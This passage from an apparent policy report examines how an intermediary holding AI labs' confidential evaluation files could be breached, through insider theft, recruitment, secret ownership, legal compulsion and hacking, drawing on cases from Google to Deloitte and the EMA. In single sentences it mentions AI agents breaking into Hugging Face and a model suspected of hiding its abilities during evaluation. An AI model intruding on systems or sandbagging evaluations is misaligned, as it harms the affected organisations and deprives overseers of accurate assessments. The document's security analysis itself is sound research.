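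Criminals want material they can sell or use for extortion, and software flaws have a ready market. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the case of Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor. According to US authorities, he sold a Russian broker called Operation Zero attack tools that exploited unknown flaws and were reportedly for sale only to the American government and certain allies. The same buyers could want an examiner's list of a lab's weaknesses. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, share traders might also want unpublished safety findings, but only until the findings became public.

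An insider can work for any of these buyers, or act out of grievance or conscience. Evidence that a lab hid a danger would lose value slowly, since a journalist or a court might still want it years later. AI agents can also break in, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the people and governments behind the older routes still matter more to an intermediary's design.

### Documented attempts on AI developers

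American intelligence agencies have described China's motive in their last two annual threat assessments. Dawn reported that, according to the 2025 assessment, China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. The 2026 assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The best evidence of actual theft comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019.

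The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The original 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted the material into a note-taking application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, Zhisuan.

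According to the indictment, Google did not detect any unauthorised uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China. The article also quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Designs for chips and data centres probably stay useful for longer than a set of model weights, because a company can use them to train one model after another.

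In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but let the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft.

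The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. So far, the case proves that an insider stole AI secrets for a Chinese business venture, but not that the Chinese government directed him.

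A case at OpenAI is at an earlier stage. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room, and the company concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

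Other attempts start outside the company. Anthropic wrote in its share-listing documents that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Labs have responded by recruiting from the intelligence agencies and closing off parts of their offices. OpenAI warns its employees about strangers who strike up conversations at playgrounds. A nonprofit examiner with a few dozen staff would struggle to match these precautions.

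Hackers already target people who work around the labs but not in them. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint said that a China-aligned group had impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). An evaluator would be an obvious target for the same trick, because it expects messages from lab employees.

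The largest campaigns on record use distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no confidential files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House, in an April 2026 memo, accused mostly China-based actors of doing this through proxy accounts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accusations come from a rival company and a rival government, but they are specific and suggest strong demand. They also show that some copiers can get much of what they want without targeting an intermediary. An examiner's files would still help these copiers if the files contained material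 that ordinary customers cannot see, such as a model's unedited reasoning.

### Recruitment and leaks

Overseers have lost secrets to the firms they oversee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, and it keeps secret which audits it will inspect so that firms cannot tidy up the files in advance. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged six people in January 2018, alleging that another inspector, Jeffrey Wada, had passed on later plans while still working at the PCAOB and looking for a job at KPMG.

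KPMG partners used the lists to review audits again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ran for nearly two years, until someone inside KPMG reported it in February 2017. KPMG dismissed its head of audit and four other partners, and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over altered audit work and cheating in internal training exams. The leak undermined the inspections, since a good result might have meant only that KPMG knew which files to check.

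An AI lab could do the same thing without a spy or a hacker. If it hired an evaluator who knew the held-out tests for its next model, it could train the model to pass them. Labs and evaluators recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and few of the labs' job offers would look suspicious.

PwC Australia shows how an adviser can misuse secrets it has promised to protect. Peter Collins, a senior tax partner, signed confidentiality agreements with the Australian Treasury while advising it on a law to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He shared details with colleagues, and PwC used them to sell companies ways around the law. The Australian Taxation Office noticed in 2016 that some companies had quickly adopted arrangements that would sidestep the law. The public learned of the leak only in January 2023, when the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers, announced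 it had ended Collins's registration.

A Senate committee titled its June 2023 report *PwC: A calculated breach of trust*. PwC Australia's chief executive resigned, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar. The confidentiality agreements had given the Treasury grounds for complaint but had not stopped a partner from emailing confidential information to people who could profit from it. PwC had a built-in conflict of interest because it advised both the government writing the law and the companies that would have to obey it.

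Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had the same worry about evaluators, fearing that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That rule would have addressed the conflict at PwC, but it would do little about a case like Sweet's, because he changed employers. It would also make it harder for an examiner to compare labs. Another proposal would have lab employees watch evaluators work. That might catch someone copying files, but it could discourage the lab's staff from speaking frankly.

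### Secret ownership

Honest employees cannot protect a company's customers if an intelligence service secretly owns the company. Crypto AG, based in neutral Switzerland, sold governments machines for encrypting their messages. In 1970 the American CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had the encryption weakened in many of the machines so that their codebreakers could read messages that customers believed were safe. More than 100 countries bought the company's equipment over the years. Most employees knew nothing about this, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran held for nine months in 1992 on suspicion of spying.

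The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020, half a century after the purchase. That November, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The damage therefore extended beyond the manufacturer to Swiss neutrality, which was a large part of what customers were paying for. The Soviet Union and China had never trusted the company enough to buy from it.

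A secret owner of an AI intermediary could read its files or, much as Crypto AG's owners did, tamper with its products. If the body supplied software for labs to run on their own computers, perhaps to confirm how much computing power a training run used, a hidden flaw in that software could send out information the body was never supposed to collect. Checking the body's shareholders would not be enough, because a large donor, a software supplier or the company that runs its computers could have the same opportunity.

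### Inspectors as cover

Intelligence services can also exploit an inspectorate without controlling it. The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied on governments to lend it inspectors and share intelligence, and its teams visited sites that no foreign spy could normally have entered.

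In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq to gather intelligence. In March the *Post* reported that American services had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras at Iraqi sites. According to its sources, the equipment had picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons for about three years, without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. This account rests largely on unnamed officials, not on a court's findings. The commission had itself used eavesdropping to uncover Iraqi concealment, which blurred the line between inspection and spying.

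The spying reports were only one of the reasons UNSCOM never recovered, but they made the commission much harder to defend. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from governments. They did not start work in Iraq until November 2002.

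UNMOVIC's staffing rule would suit an AI intermediary too, since an evaluator on loan from a national agency would still depend on that agency for their career. Hidden equipment is a harder problem, because a government might be able to tamper with an intermediary's monitoring tools while they were being built or delivered, without anyone at the intermediary knowing. Outsiders may also attack an inspectorate directly, as Russian officers tried to do to the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, in 2018.

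### Legal compulsion

A government may not need to spy on a body within its borders, because it can order the body to hand over what it has. In the United States, a federal grand jury can subpoena documents. The Stored Communications Act lets investigators get stored files and emails from the company that hosts them, and a judge can forbid that company to tell its customer. Since 2018 the law has made clear that American providers must produce data they control even if they store it abroad, so investigators could reach a Swiss or Singaporean intermediary's data if it used an American cloud company.

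The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further when the target is a foreign power or its agent. It lets a special court order a landlord, custodian or other named person to help with secret surveillance or searches. An organisation that a foreign government directs and controls counts as a foreign power. If the court accepted that a Chinese AI developer met that definition, it could order an American intermediary to help investigators obtain the developer's material and to keep that help secret.

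American developers could also face demands for their own secrets. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training of the most powerful models, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Private lawsuits are another route, because a party to a federal case can subpoena documents from an organisation that is not involved in it. A judge may block or limit a demand for trade secrets but does not have to. If two labs sued each other, either could therefore subpoena an intermediary that held files on both.

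Chinese law is broader and gives the recipient less chance to object. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law applies abroad, but it refers to citizens, so a foreign lab might worry about a Chinese citizen working for an intermediary in London, particularly one with family in China.

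An American organisation can challenge most government demands before an independent court, while a Chinese one has no comparable protection against its security services. That difference matters a great deal to an American lab choosing where to send its files. It would reassure a Chinese lab much less, because the judges protecting it would belong to its main rival's government, and some would sit in secret.

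### Why suspicion would remain between rivals from different countries

An intermediary can separate its teams so that staff who examine one lab never see another lab's files. This separation deals with the conflict of interest at PwC, but it can't stop a court order, a secret owner or a government that has tampered with the equipment, since these act on the whole organisation. Whoever administers the computers for all the teams may also be able to see every lab's files.

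An intermediary's clean record should reassure a lab only a little. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign service controls the intermediary, and a 3% chance each year that such control would be exposed. After ten years without a scandal, the lab should still put the chance of control at about 16%, because a well-run operation would probably have stayed hidden for that long. These numbers are illustrative, but Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for much longer than ten years.

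Moving the body to a neutral country would reduce the legal risk, though Crypto AG was also based in a neutral country. Hiring staff from both sides might reassure each government that it had someone watching, but it would also give each government someone to pressure. American and Chinese labs would therefore have reason to limit what they showed the body even if all its staff were honest. Two American labs would find sharing easier, because they answer to the same courts and mainly fear each other.

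Suspicion of spying can also be a convenient excuse for resisting inspection. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years before the American press reports, and it turned out to have grounds for the complaint. But until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme, and the inspectors were right that it had. A lab that refuses an examiner on security grounds may likewise have both a real fear of espionage and something to hide.

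## What happened when audit firms and advisers were breached?

Hackers have stolen clients' secrets from law firms, business newswires and at least one large audit firm. Sometimes they targeted a firm for its clients. In other cases they attacked a program that many organisations used, and the firm was one of hundreds of victims. An AI intermediary would face both risks, and a measure that works well against one may do little against the other.

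### The newswire thefts

Listed companies send their earnings announcements to a newswire, which releases them to investors and the press at an agreed time. Until then, the newswire holds information that could move the share prices of many companies. eWeek describes newswires as a "choke point" where hackers can intercept valuable information.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ivan Turchynov*, an indictment made public in August 2015, accuses two Ukrainian hackers, Ivan Turchynov and Oleksandr Ieremenko, of stealing unpublished press releases from three newswires. They allegedly began with SQL injection, sending a website commands that its database carries out, and also used employees' stolen logins and planted malware. They gained access to more than 150,000 releases, and their partners traded shares before about 800 of them were published.

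| Newswire | Period of access | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marketwired | February 2010 to November 2013 | SQL injection, with at least 390 attempts in three months of 2012; stolen logins |
| PR Newswire | July 2010 to January 2011 | Ended when the company changed its network |
| PR Newswire | July 2011 to March 2012 | Malware, which the company found and removed |
| PR Newswire | January to March 2013 | The company detected the intrusion after about five weeks |
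| Business Wire | March to June 2012 | Logins of about 15 employees; malware |

PR Newswire seems to have ended the first intrusion by accident, but it detected the third quickly. When it shut the hackers out in 2011 and again in 2013, they increased their activity at Marketwired, where they still had access. This fits the model described earlier, in which attackers move their effort between targets. If one AI examiner or lab improves its defences, the others may see more attacks.

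The traders sent the hackers "shopping lists" of the releases they wanted and paid them partly with a percentage of the profits, according to *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). In one case described by the SEC (2015), a company sent a newswire a warning of lower-than-expected earnings on 1 May 2013, 36 minutes before it was published. The traders began betting against the company's shares ten minutes after the warning arrived, and they made $511,000.

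Those 36 minutes matter for any intermediary that plans to protect itself by deleting files quickly. A stolen release was worthless to the traders once the newswire had published it, so deleting old files would hardly have helped. The hackers profited because they were already inside when each new release arrived. Deletion limits what an intruder can take at one time, but an intruder who stays for years can copy everything that passes through, so the body also has to detect intruders early.

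Prosecutors put the traders' profits at about $30 million, while the SEC put them at more than $100 million. Much of the difference is probably because the SEC initially sued 32 defendants and prosecutors charged nine people. Orrick's *Traders Who Allegedly Profited from Hacked News Releases Settle With SEC* (2015) reports that two of the SEC's defendants, who had allegedly made $25 million, agreed a month later to pay $30 million. The authorities arrested five of the nine people on the day they announced the charges and seized accounts holding more than $6.5 million. They had arrested another hacker, Vadym Iermolovych, in November 2014, and he later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

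### The law firms

Lawyers who work on a takeover know the planned price before the market does. In December 2016, prosecutors in New York charged three men, two from Macau and one from mainland China, with stealing such information from two international law firms. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Arrest Of Macau Resident And Unsealing Of Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the men exchanged a list of eleven partners at one firm, used an employee's stolen login to put malware on the firm's web server, and from there reached its email. In August 2014, they allegedly copied more than 40 gigabytes of data over at least eight days.

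One of those partners was advising a company considering buying the drug maker Intermune. Roche bought Intermune instead, but the men still made about $380,000 because Intermune's shares rose by about 40%. They allegedly made another $1.4 million from Intel's purchase of Altera, and $841,000 from a deal the other law firm was advising on. Prosecutors estimated the total at more than $4 million. The SEC put it at about $3 million in its civil complaint, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC Charges Three Chinese Nationals With Insider Trading* (2017).

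Prosecutors did not say when either firm noticed the intruders, but the men were still copying email from one firm about six months after breaking in. A&O Shearman reports that the SEC identified the scheme with new tools for analysing share trading. The SEC also asked a court to freeze the men's assets. The case was the first in which the SEC had charged anyone with hacking a law firm's network, according to the announcement reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *BREAKING STORY*.

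The same men allegedly tried to break into five other law firms, making more than 100,000 attempts between March and September 2015. Prosecutors did not accuse them of succeeding at any of the five, so some firms' defences may have been good enough to keep out persistent criminals. The men also ran a robotics start-up, and prosecutors say they used some of the same servers to steal design drawings from two other robotics companies. They allegedly sought merger plans from advisers, but took designs directly from robotics companies. An attacker who wants a training recipe may go to the lab that wrote it, while one who wants to compare several labs has more reason to target the examiner they share.

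Spies have also broken into law firms, and they have stayed longer. In September 2025, Google's security researchers described a campaign by suspected Chinese spies against American law firms, technology companies and outsourcing firms. The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. That was often longer than the victims kept their computer logs, so investigators could not always tell how the spies had got in. In October 2025, Williams & Connolly, a Washington law firm, said hackers had used a previously unknown software flaw to enter a small number of its lawyers' email accounts. The firm said it had no evidence that they had taken files from its databases of client documents. Press reports linked that attack to China too.

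### Deloitte and the number of clients affected

Deloitte is one of the four largest audit firms and also advises companies on computer security. On 25 September 2017, *The Guardian* reported that hackers had broken into the firm's email. According to National Law Review, the newspaper said the hackers had used an administrator's account that required only a password and no second step, such as a code sent to a phone. Deloitte reportedly discovered the break-in in March 2017, when the hackers might already have had access for four or five months.

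Deloitte (2017) confirmed that an attacker had used compromised login details to enter one cloud-based email platform. It said it was already introducing a second login step when the attack happened and had since finished. It contacted the authorities and brought in outside investigators. In its statements, Deloitte did not say when the break-in happened or when it was discovered.

The number of clients affected is still in dispute. Fortune's *Here's How Many Deloitte Clients Were Impacted by Hacking* (2017) relays a report by *The Guardian*, based on unnamed sources, that the server held emails from some 350 clients, including US government agencies. Deloitte told the newspaper that the hack had "impacted" only six. Both figures could be correct. The larger one counts clients whose emails the intruder might have been able to read. Deloitte reached its figure by using logs to identify the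 messages the intruder targeted, then having people read each one for sensitive information.

An anonymous insider described a much worse breach to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site. The insider said the hackers had reached every administrator account and the entire email database, and that investigators had traced several gigabytes of data to a server in Britain. The insider also said Deloitte still didn't know how much it had lost and had not told its advisory clients. KrebsOnSecurity also published a notice from October 2016 ordering Deloitte's American staff to change their passwords within days. Deloitte may therefore have suspected a problem months before March 2017, although companies order password changes for other reasons.

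The published accounts do not settle who was right. A lab whose examiner was breached in this way would want to know everything the intruder could have reached, because it could not safely assume that its other secrets were untouched. It would also want to know whether the intruder could have altered the logs, since an administrator's account sometimes allows this.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or anyone who profited. *Deloitte Gets Hacked* (Roberts, 2017) suggested that the hackers wanted information to sell or trade on, but that was a guess. Deloitte's own review found that the attacker was looking for working login details, which could have opened other systems, perhaps including clients'. The emails may therefore not have been the main target.

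### Accounting firms in the MOVEit attack

In May 2023 Clop, a Russian-speaking extortion gang, began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a program that organisations use to send each other files. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, announced the flaw within days, but Clop had already copied many customers' data, without needing to pick out accounting firms. Fortune (2024), citing a report by the investigations company Kroll, puts the number of affected institutions at almost 1,000, including Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY) and Deutsche Bank.

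Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the Clop gang threatened to publish data from PwC and EY unless they paid. PwC said it had stopped using MOVEit and contacted the "small number of clients" whose files were affected. CRN's *PwC* quotes the firm as saying that its own network was not compromised and that it had used the program for only a limited number of clients. According to SC Media, Clop claimed to have taken 121 gigabytes from PwC and 3 from EY. Clop had reason to exaggerate, and the volume of data reveals little about how sensitive it was. Cyber Daily reports that Clop posted 11 batches of PwC's data online, which suggests that PwC had not paid. In a statement quoted in the same article, Deloitte said that it made limited use of MOVEit and had seen no evidence that clients' data was affected.

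PwC's own network was secure, but that was little help to the clients whose files had been in MOVEit. An AI intermediary could likewise keep its archive offline and still lose material through the program it uses to receive files from labs. Data can also be exposed through software that a contractor uses. SC Media reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, lost retirees' names, birth dates and social security numbers because one of its contractors had used MOVEit, although the attack never reached the fund's own systems. AI labs also share suppliers, which creates similar risks.

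Deleting files promptly would have helped more in the MOVEit breaches than at the newswires. Clop copied what it found on MOVEit servers within a short period, so a firm that deleted each file after delivery would have had fewer files exposed. A second login step would not have helped, because the flaw let Clop in without a password.

### Why the cases cannot show how often this happens

These cases became public for unusual reasons. The newswire and law-firm thieves traded shares, which left records for the SEC to analyse. Someone told a newspaper about the Deloitte breach, and Clop publicly named its victims to pressure them. A spy who stole an examiner's notes for a government would not need to trade shares or demand a ransom, so the theft might never become public.

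The known cases also leave out all the advisers who kept their clients' secrets safe. To estimate the yearly chance of a break-in, one would need to know how many firms held valuable secrets, for how long, and how many lost them without noticing. In the New York law-firm case, the men allegedly broke into two of the seven firms they targeted, which is something like a rate. But that case covers only one group, which probably came to the SEC's attention because two of its attacks had worked. The 10% yearly risk used for an intermediary in the earlier model is therefore still an illustration. The cases do show that ordinary methods, such as using a stolen password, have been enough to get at many clients' secrets.

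### Did the clients leave?

Deloitte did not lose enough clients for it to show in its accounts. Deloitte (2018) reported that revenue rose by 11.3% to $43.2 billion in the year to May 2018, which included the months after the hack became public. Audit revenue grew by 7.7%. Its security advice division grew by 12%, and the division's new services included help with breach notification. In a separate announcement, Deloitte (2018) said the research firm Gartner had ranked it first in the world by security consulting revenue for 2017, the sixth year in a row.

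The figures come from Deloitte and cover its whole business worldwide, so individual clients may still have left. The firm might also have grown faster without the hack. Even so, the figures suggest that customers punished Deloitte only mildly, if at all. PwC Australia fared much worse, losing its government consulting business after a partner misused the Treasury's secrets. Clients may be more willing to forgive a firm for being hacked than for misusing their information.

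Large companies also have few alternatives. Only four audit firms have the size and reach that most multinationals want, and a firm that already does certain other work for a company often can't be its auditor. Changing auditors is expensive, and a client can't easily tell whether the new firm's security is better. The threat of losing business after a breach may therefore be too weak to make an intermediary spend enough on security, as in Ahnert and colleagues' model.

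In one respect, AI labs could leave an intermediary more easily than listed companies can leave an auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, but most outside examination of AI labs is still voluntary, so a lab could respond to a leak by refusing to let any examiner in. The risk of losing every client at once gives an intermediary a stronger reason than Deloitte had to invest in security, but also to play down a breach.

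## What happened when regulators and inspectorates were breached?

Intruders have also reached secrets that companies gave to public bodies, including banks' examination files, vaccine makers' applications and chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities. A company can drop its law firm after a breach, but the law usually requires it to keep answering its regulator. These cases show how companies respond when they no longer trust a regulator they must still deal with.

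### The OCC's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises about 1,000 banking institutions. According to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), they hold 67% of American bank assets. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly send the OCC accounts of their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Banks even send it the contents of national security letters, which can name the secret targets of espionage and terrorism investigations.

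An intruder had access to some of the email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for 21 months. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that the intruder had access from May 2023 to about 103 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, and roughly 150,000 emails. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the intruder had used a service account with administrator privileges. Service accounts let software work without a person logging in. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC that the account was interacting oddly with staff mailboxes, and the OCC disabled it the next day.

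The banks learned how serious the breach was much later. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that it had found a "limited number" of affected accounts and no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any "missed internal findings". Although banks must tell the OCC about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, some discovered the extent of the OCC's own breach only when Bloomberg reported it that month, according to Robertson and colleagues.

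The OCC's notices describe the incident as unauthorized access, although CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* calls it a theft. The agency worked out which messages and attachments the intruder had opened, and outside investigators found no sign that the intruder had reached the agency's other systems. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruder kept copies or used them, and no official has named a culprit. Banks still had to assume that their information had been copied, since anyone who can open an email can copy it.

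JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Banking Dive, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Bank of America did the same. Citigroup kept sharing information electronically. A source told Banking Dive that Citi didn't send classified information by email, but the bank was also under an OCC enforcement order, which may have made it reluctant to defy the agency. Advisers told S&P Global Market Intelligence that banks could use paper and flash drives instead, but that these were less efficient.

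The OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access throughout, so the banks had closed one route to their information without refusing supervision. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' move "historic", but his view that it signalled a fundamental breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them seems too strong.

The banks' lobbyists used the breach to argue for wider changes. In a June 2025 letter to the Treasury secretary, the securities trade association SIFMA (2025) and three other groups called federal agencies "concentrated repositories of sensitive information". They wanted banks to keep their most sensitive files on their own systems, where examiners could read them. They also complained that some examiners had kept requesting files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating, and that banks had to reconnect before finishing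 their own security checks.

According to the letter, bank staff reported an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, a quarter of them duplicating other agencies' requests. If those figures are right, regulators could request less information and still learn as much. But the industry has an interest in lighter supervision. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, which announces a later paper by nine trade groups, argues that granular details of sensitive data, such as plans of a bank's cyber defences, are often irrelevant to an examiner's job. An examiner who saw only the bank's summary, however, might miss a weakness that the bank did not want to discuss.

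The regulators accepted much of the security case. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), issued in July, allows examiners to read highly sensitive material on site or on the bank's systems, or to accept redacted versions and summaries. Banks propose what counts as highly sensitive, but examiners decide how to handle it and can still take a copy if their superiors approve. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, which had signed the June 2025 letter, was encouraged.

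The three agencies also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours, though banks can't enforce this promise in court. The 72 hours start only when an agency has good reason to believe there has been a breach and has determined which banks it affects. In mid-April 2025, two months after confirming the intrusion, the OCC was still working out whose information the emails contained, so the new promise might have allowed the same delay.

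### Rival vaccine makers' files at the EMA

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU. In late 2020 it held confidential applications from competing makers of covid-19 vaccines, much as an intermediary might hold secrets from rival AI labs. The cyberattack it announced that December exposed documents about two competing vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said in a statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*, that someone had unlawfully accessed documents about their vaccine on an EMA server. Mezher (2021), in *Cyberattack*, reports that Moderna, their main competitor, also acknowledged access to its documents.

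EMA said the attack was limited to a single IT application, but by 12 January 2021 some of the documents had reached the internet (Oakes, 2021, *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*). Three days later, EMA disclosed that the leak included internal emails from November about vaccine evaluation. The perpetrators had manipulated some of the emails "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

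Later that month the agency confirmed that the individual emails were authentic. The leakers had selected messages from different people, combined them and added their own titles. *The BMJ* then reported that the leaked material showed reviewers' concerns about the quality of early commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine, which the agency considered settled before it approved the product. The leakers had used real doubts to create a misleading picture, and the agency could not fully correct it without publishing more confidential correspondence.

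An AI examiner's drafts could be misused in the same way. An evaluator might suspect in March that a model was hiding its abilities, then rule this out in April. Someone could damage both the lab and the examiner, without forging anything, by publishing only the March emails.

The EMA did not publicly name the attackers. In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese and Russian spies had broken into the agency in separate operations during 2020.

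The vaccine makers kept dealing with the agency after the breach. AstraZeneca applied for approval of its vaccine in January 2021, and Johnson & Johnson in February. They could not sell across the EU without approval, and during a pandemic a delay would have harmed them and the public far more than another leak.

### Unpublished earnings in the SEC's EDGAR system

American listed companies file their accounts through EDGAR, the SEC's online database. A company can send a test filing to check that the system will process the real one, and some companies put genuine, unpublished results in their tests.

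In January 2019, prosecutors in New Jersey charged two Ukrainians, Artem Radchenko and Oleksandr Ieremenko, over the theft of thousands of these files in 2016. According to the indictment, they used phishing emails, malware and directory traversal (manipulating a web request to reach files that a site is not meant to show). On 19 May 2016 a company sent a test filing at 3.32pm, and the hackers allegedly had a copy six minutes later. An associate bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before the market closed. The company then announced that it expected record earnings, and the associate made more than $270,000. In its own civil case, the SEC counted trades before 157 earnings announcements and put the profits at $4.1 million or more.

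Charges against Ieremenko over the newswire thefts became public in August 2015, and prosecutors say the EDGAR conspiracy began in February 2016. The SEC held some of the same information as the newswires, so a thief who had lost access to the newswires could look for it at the SEC instead.

The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not announce the intrusion until September 2017, after its enforcement staff had linked it to possible illegal trading. In 2018 its inspector general, who audits the agency from within, concluded that the SEC had not managed EDGAR as well as the system's importance required and had lacked an effective process for handling incidents.

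Companies kept filing with the SEC because the law required it. The SEC stopped asking for social security numbers and birth dates on several forms where it did not need them, and it has since reduced the personal data in its database of share trading.

### Chemical plants' weak points in the CSAT portal

The Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) was an online portal through which plants told the cybersecurity agency CISA which dangerous chemicals they held. High-risk plants also submitted assessments of how terrorists might attack them, plans for preventing such attacks, and the names of workers to be checked against terrorist watchlists. Of all the material in these cases, the plants' assessments most resemble an AI examiner's notes on a lab's unfixed security weaknesses.

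Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti device that provided remote access to CISA's systems. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands, and used it several times over two days. On 19 January CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same type of device against flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

CISA noticed the activity on 26 January and took the portal offline. It found no evidence that anyone had copied data. It had encrypted the files, and the intruder's access did not include the keys. But CISA could not rule out access to the data, so in June it warned plants and workers that the intruder might have seen their information. It has not publicly named the intruder.

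Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so by the time of the breach plants had not needed to submit anything for six months, but the portal still held years of earlier submissions. CISA should arguably have deleted most of them by then. It may have expected Congress to revive the programme, but keeping the files left plants exposed for the sake of inspections that CISA no longer had the power to carry out.

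Collecting less data also had a small drawback. CISA had not asked for the addresses of the workers it checked, so it had to rely on their employers to pass on the warning.

### Three more targets: the OPCW, OPM and the Treasury

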